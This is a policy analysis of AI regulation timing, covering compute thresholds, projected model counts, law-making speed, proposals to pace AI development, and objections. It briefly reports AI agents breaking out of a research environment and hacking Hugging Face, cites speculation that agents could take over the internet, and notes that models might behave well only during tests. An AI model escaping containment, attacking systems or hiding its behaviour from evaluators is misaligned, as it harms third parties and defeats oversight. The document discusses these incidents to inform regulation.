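At first, the largest known runs grew faster than this trend. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it exceeded the EU's threshold in the same month that negotiators agreed on it. In February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 used nine times as much and became the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, so no released model is known to have crossed the order's threshold while it was in force. The compute used by the largest known run then barely increased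 until mid-2026, so the thresholds have recently become outdated more slowly than the trend implies.

The work a threshold creates for regulators depends on how many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected this number to 2028. They estimated that the compute used for AI worldwide would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median projections, with 90% intervals in brackets.

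| Year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above the EU's compute threshold grows much more slowly than the compute of the largest model. In the median projection, that number doubles in about 15 months at the 2026 rate and 24 months at the 2028 rate. Growth slows because the total rises faster than the number of models added each year. By 2028, the regulator's caseload would be growing at about the pace of Moore's law.

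Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both projections start from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would. Epoch AI also projected more than 200 such models by the start of 2030, with a range from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. The middle case assumes someone will spend $200 billion on a single computing cluster.

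Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the observed numbers fell within their intervals. However, they had built the model with data from the same years, so a later count is a better test. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have been, which is consistent with a projection of 45 by the end of the year.

The number of models regulators have to supervise could be lower, because some of these models are never sold in the EU, or higher, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own. Regulators depend on developers for compute figures. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure. Epoch AI marks 10 of its 33 entries as speculative, and when it infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are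 off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### Gains that the thresholds miss

Capable models can also fall below a threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. If so, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take a tenth of that 28 months later. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same estimate, a developer could have matched it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, the month of the EU deal. *Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that smaller models trained on less data can even set the state of the art, and calls the American threshold of 10²⁶ arbitrary.

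As a result, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable, while efficient developers can reach the same capabilities below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also leave more of the efficiently trained ones uncovered.

Caputo describes a different gap. Legislators set the thresholds when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers have since gained a great deal from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer a question. Caputo argues that the EU's threshold may miss these gains unless regulators stretch the meaning of "training" compute quite far.

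AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which officially explains the threshold, counts compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Reinforcement learning before release should therefore count, and SB 53 names it explicitly. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, so two models with the same training compute can have the same legal status even if one is far more capable because it works on each problem for hours.

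### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the EU's law requires the Commission to amend the law's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is much quicker than a new law. The Commission writes the act itself, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

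The Commission has not yet used this power, and on 27 July 2026, 32 months after the deal, the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Two models from the French company Mistral were on Epoch AI's list. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting companies contest the classification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

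Raising the threshold for the EU's presumption to 10²⁶ FLOP would have removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from its coverage. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above that level, though eight had no estimate.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. They project that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which makes it easier for a regulator to plan its staff. This threshold suits risks that come from being ahead of everyone else, such as capabilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, the threshold would stop covering new models at that level once the largest ones were ten times bigger.

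In the United States, Biden's order required the Commerce Department to replace the initial thresholds with better definitions, but that mandate ended when the order was revoked. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so any change to the threshold requires another bill.

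## What the comparison implies for the window for regulation

The usual argument for regulating AI early has four premises: AI capability grows quickly, lawmaking is slow, serious harm becomes possible at some level of capability, and rules made after that point come too late. If all four are true, legislators have to start before they can see the harm. A short doubling time supports the first premise, but legislators can use it to set a deadline only if they also know the level at which serious harm becomes possible.

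### When a doubling time gives a deadline

Suppose a measure of capability stands at x₀ today and doubles every T months. If harm begins at level H and a law takes L months to pass, legislators can wait

s = T · log₂(H/x₀) − L

months before they start work. A negative s means that the law will be late even if they start today. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon and compares a law that takes nine months, as California's and New York's did, with one that takes 39 months, like the EU's AI Act.

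| Time horizon at which harm begins | 9-month law, T = 3.6 months | 9-month law, T = 7 months | 39-month law, T = 3.6 months | 39-month law, T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5 months late | 2 months late | 35 months late | 32 months late |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2 months late | 5 months to spare | 32 months late | 25 months late |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 11 months to spare | 31 months to spare | 19 months late | 1 month to spare |
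| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 23 months to spare | 54 months to spare | 7 months late | 24 months to spare |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a law that takes nine months could come five months too late or almost two years early, depending only on the time horizon at which harm begins. Nobody has shown that harm begins at any of these levels. Time horizons may also be the wrong scale, because METR measures them mostly on software tasks, and performance on those is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

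People who give deadlines therefore tend to rely on judgment about particular dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A bill introduced in January 2027 and passed in nine months would become law in October, after that period had ended. But the estimate reflects Amodei's own worry about one kind of attack and does not come from a trend line.

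The fourth premise is not always true either. In 1937 the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. That law has protected people ever since. Late rules can still work when each accident is limited and the same kind of accident would otherwise happen again. They don't help against irreversible harm, so the argument for acting early depends on how likely such harm is as well as on how fast AI improves.

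### Why faster lawmaking is not enough

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the pacing problem. Passing laws faster would narrow the gap but would not remove the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* is a version of this Collingridge dilemma.

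The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came too early to deal with general-purpose models. Similarly, Amodei argues that the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

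Dependence on AI models is growing. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the British government began to assess what losing access to such models would cost the economy. A country that has to make this calculation will find it harder to order a model off the market.

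Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Some AI proposals follow this advice by leaving the exact requirement open. Representative Sam Liccardo of California proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, define the industry's best safety practices and raise the standard as those practices improve. Developers whose models meet the standard for a category of risk would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. The standard could keep up with the technology without a new vote in Congress, but it would be only as strict as the most careful company's practices. If no developer knows how to control its models, every model could meet the standard and still be unsafe.

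### The time between first appearance and wide access

Harm may become widespread only some time after the first model is capable of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability each year. The performance effect lets every developer do more with the same budget, so those with the largest budgets can stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first. A dangerous capability would therefore appear at one or two rich companies before it spread.

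Section 3 gives a rough idea of how fast access widens. If effective compute doubles about every six months on a flat budget, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability halves in the same time. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10 million to match after 20 months and about $1 million after 40. Either period is long enough for a legislature to pass a law.

But few people need to train a model if they can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished model's internal settings. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used its capability index to estimate an average lag of about three months.

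The three-month lag between closed and open models is shorter than one doubling of the time horizon at the recent pace, and no law in Section 7 passed that quickly. The real lag may be longer than benchmarks suggest, because developers often train open models on the outputs of closed ones, which can raise test scores more than general ability. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models.

A company can lengthen this period by limiting access. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Governments can also use the time to prepare, as Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend, but only if they know that the capability exists. Even a rule that only requires companies to report early on what their models can do might give the authorities several months of warning.

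### Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months, warning that the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". It cited rapid recent progress, including a rise from 2% to 49% in a year in the best score it listed on the software test SWE-bench. A year earlier, it had warned that AI might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in biological and other weapons within two to three years.

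The deadline passed at the end of April 2026. By then the following rules existed:

| Place | Position at the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models in force, but the Commission could not yet enforce them |
| California | SB 53 in force since January |
| New York | RAISE Act signed, with duties starting in January 2027 |
| United States (federal) | No statute on frontier models, and Biden's reporting order revoked |

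Illinois also passed a law, SB 315, which Amodei dates to early 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. The state laws rely on disclosure, and none requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

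Over the same eighteen months, models improved more than the older trend implied. In that time, a time horizon grows 6-fold if it doubles every seven months and 23-fold if it doubles every four. METR's estimate of the best models' time horizon grew about 14-fold between early 2025 and early 2026 alone. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide and that biological risks "may soon follow". So Anthropic's forecast was about right for cybersecurity but had not yet come true for biology.

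Eighteen months was a reasonable guess about when the risks would become serious, but it is less clear whether the window for regulation closed then. The US government took its most forceful action so far in June 2026, six weeks after the deadline, so governments had not lost the ability to respond. The Hugging Face attack came a month later, and no law then in force was designed to stop it. In September, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) and urged the AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

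### Requiring models to pass safety tests

In 2024, Anthropic preferred disclosure rules. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in June, the company thought that the form of the risks was too unclear for anything stricter, and that detailed rules might create pointless work while missing the real dangers. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

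The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and start bringing in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. A government agency could fine them or stop new releases, either directly or by going to court.

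Some of these intervals are long compared with the recent pace of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 1.7 times in six months, so it could triple between two risk reports. The framework allows for the possibility that reports may need to become more frequent. It also calls for the agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and suggests adding a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

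A harder problem is that reliable tests may not exist. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature group of independent evaluators yet, and even METR, an experienced evaluator, has had difficulty measuring the newest models. If regulators approve a model based on weak tests, the public may trust the model too much. Amodei's case for binding rules is strongest in cybersecurity, where evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a test system. It is weaker for loss of control, because a capable model might behave well only during tests.

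Congress has begun to consider rules of this kind. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, only seven weeks after releasing it as a discussion draft. Passing a bill takes longer. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December, Congress had passed no new AI law since Amodei's September essay.

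### Slowing AI down

If lawmakers cannot speed up enough, developers could slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. According to Fortune (2026), they thought the world lacked both the technical and the governance tools to slow down.

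Companies find it hard to slow down on their own because they face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and barely changes the overall pace. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

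**Waiting periods**

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals, though Amodei said Anthropic's wait might get longer.

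By a simple calculation, such waits could give policymakers about 2 to 10 more months. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, each generation brings the same improvement, and all work on the next one stops during the wait. A 90-day wait would then lengthen each cycle to about nine months and the doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.4. The time horizon would take 30 months instead of 20 to grow from 40 hours to a working year. It would take 27 months with a 60-day wait and 22 with Anthropic's 14 days.

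These are upper limits, because researchers would keep working during the wait and could still use older models. Anthropic's version would give legislators less than two extra months before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year. The wait may be more useful for finding faults in a new model before that model influences its successor.

Amodei also wants evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, like the officials that bank supervisors place in large banks. He wants the government to have the power to stop a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei now favours blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than limiting the compute that companies use for research. A capability threshold rewards companies for improving their safeguards, but enforcing it requires reliable tests, which are still missing,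 while compute is easier for officials to measure.

**The AI Futures Project's options**

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options, which they call tentative:

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models and could, for example, use all their compute to serve customers | A stopgap until better rules exist |
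| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to safety work published openly | Controls compute, not risk itself |
| Age limit | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to automate AI research | Age is only a rough guide to danger |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which has to stay below a maximum | Subjective, and open to misuse or error by the government |

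The second option would leave at most 5% of compute for all other work, including training more capable models. Under the third, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, the AI doing research would be 2.5 doublings behind the newest models, so its time horizon would be less than a fifth as long as theirs. Both options are far stricter than a 14-day wait.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if officials can run it well. Their example limit keeps the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe below 1% a month. That would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and no assessor has a proven method for telling 1% from 0.1%. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start pacing with little preparation, but that more preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective.

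**Capability limits**

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned with human aims. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

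This proposal addresses the problem that the harmful level is unknown, since developers would stop at each limit until they had evidence that going further was safe. But someone has to measure the level, which again requires reliable tests. Parekh adds that OpenAI's proposal gives the government no role and has no means of enforcement.

**Objections to pacing**

Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Critics make the same objection to merely slowing it. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. This reply is more convincing while China is behind, because a Chinese developer that had caught up would have less to copy, and only an international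 agreement could slow it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay does promise developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's interest in a rule is a reason to have legislators write it and outsiders enforce it, though that interest does not make the rule bad.

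There is some evidence that companies can slow down when they choose to. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Six weeks is less than half the recent doubling time, but it was apparently long enough to be useful.

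### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. One advantage of a ban over rules that react to each new model is that legislators do not need to predict when AI will become dangerous, provided they set the ban well below any plausible danger level.

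It is difficult to decide which systems a ban should cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. If so, the bill would take away tools that people already use. A narrow definition would avoid this but leave less margin for error and again require a good estimate of where the danger begins. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

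Neither version is likely to pass quickly. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in Washington when technology executives called for regulation in September. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but might take a long time to do so. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

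### Preparing society to withstand harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the window is much wider than the capability trends suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. Most effects on society, good or bad, come with adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around the motors. On this view, AI's effects on society need not double every four months even if its capability does.

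Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whichever model causes it. Better software security, for example, protects against attackers whether they use an open-weight or a closed model. Resilience also does not require a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such controls are hard to enforce and concentrate power.

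Slow adoption delays some harms less than others. A hospital may take years to change how it works, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need any institution to adopt them. AI companies also adopt AI quickly, and Section 5 gave evidence that it is speeding up their research.

Revenue growth suggests that paying customers are also adopting AI quickly. According to Kahn, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, which implies a doubling time of less than three months. Sales can grow this fast while most organisations still use AI for only a few tasks, so this growth does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. But it is fast enough that policymakers should keep checking the assumption that adoption is slow.

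Anthropic's framework recommends similar resilience measures alongside its rules for developers, and warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and cannot be set up in a crisis. Such projects have a large L in the formula at the start of this section, so even someone who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly has a reason to start early.

### The case against new rules

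David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, opposes most of these proposals. He compares an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues American driving licences, and argues that models would wait in long queues for approval. He also argues that China would not adopt the same limits, so American companies would fall behind. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

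The concern about approval queues has some merit when progress is rapid. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a model that waits three months for approval may be almost a full doubling behind an unregulated rival's model when it goes on sale. The same wait would hardly matter for a product that improved at the pace of Moore's law. Regulators would need firm time limits and enough staff to meet them, or the rules would set developers back more than supporters of the rules expect.

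Kahn replies that many industries remain competitive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must meet food-safety standards. China also already has some AI laws stricter than America's, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is weak because San Francisco's restaurants do not compete with China's, but it does show that fixed costs need not drive small firms out of business.

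The details of a proposal matter more than its supporters in judging whether it would lead to regulatory capture. Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all start-ups, because it would not apply to developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. Sacks objected to the November plan partly because its costs would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting small developers addresses the concern about capture, but other measures would have to deal with the risks from small models.

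### If progress stalls

All the proposals for urgent action would lose support if AI stopped improving for a while. Leicht warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (August 2024) that a plateau could make earlier warnings look like false alarms. Policymakers would then distrust the people who gave those warnings, as well as their proposals, while industry pressed for fewer rules to revive growth.

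Risks could build up during a plateau. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more people would start using AI, so the next advance would spread through a world with far more computing power and far more dependence on AI. Leicht imagines today's language models arriving when compute was 100 times cheaper. At the current rate of improvement in price-performance, that drop would take about 11 years, and a three-year plateau would bring only a 3.4-fold gain. Cheaper chips would therefore have only a modest effect after a short plateau, though wider adoption could still make the next advance more disruptive.

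The plateau has not come so far. Progress sped up after Leicht wrote, and anyone who had delayed regulation in the expectation of a pause would have lost two years. But spending on training runs cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long, so a slowdown remains possible. Leicht advises advocates to admit this, and governments to build expertise, access to models and monitoring tools before they are needed. A regulator with these would be useful whether the doubling time was four months or four years, but it would still need legal powers to act on the dangers it found.
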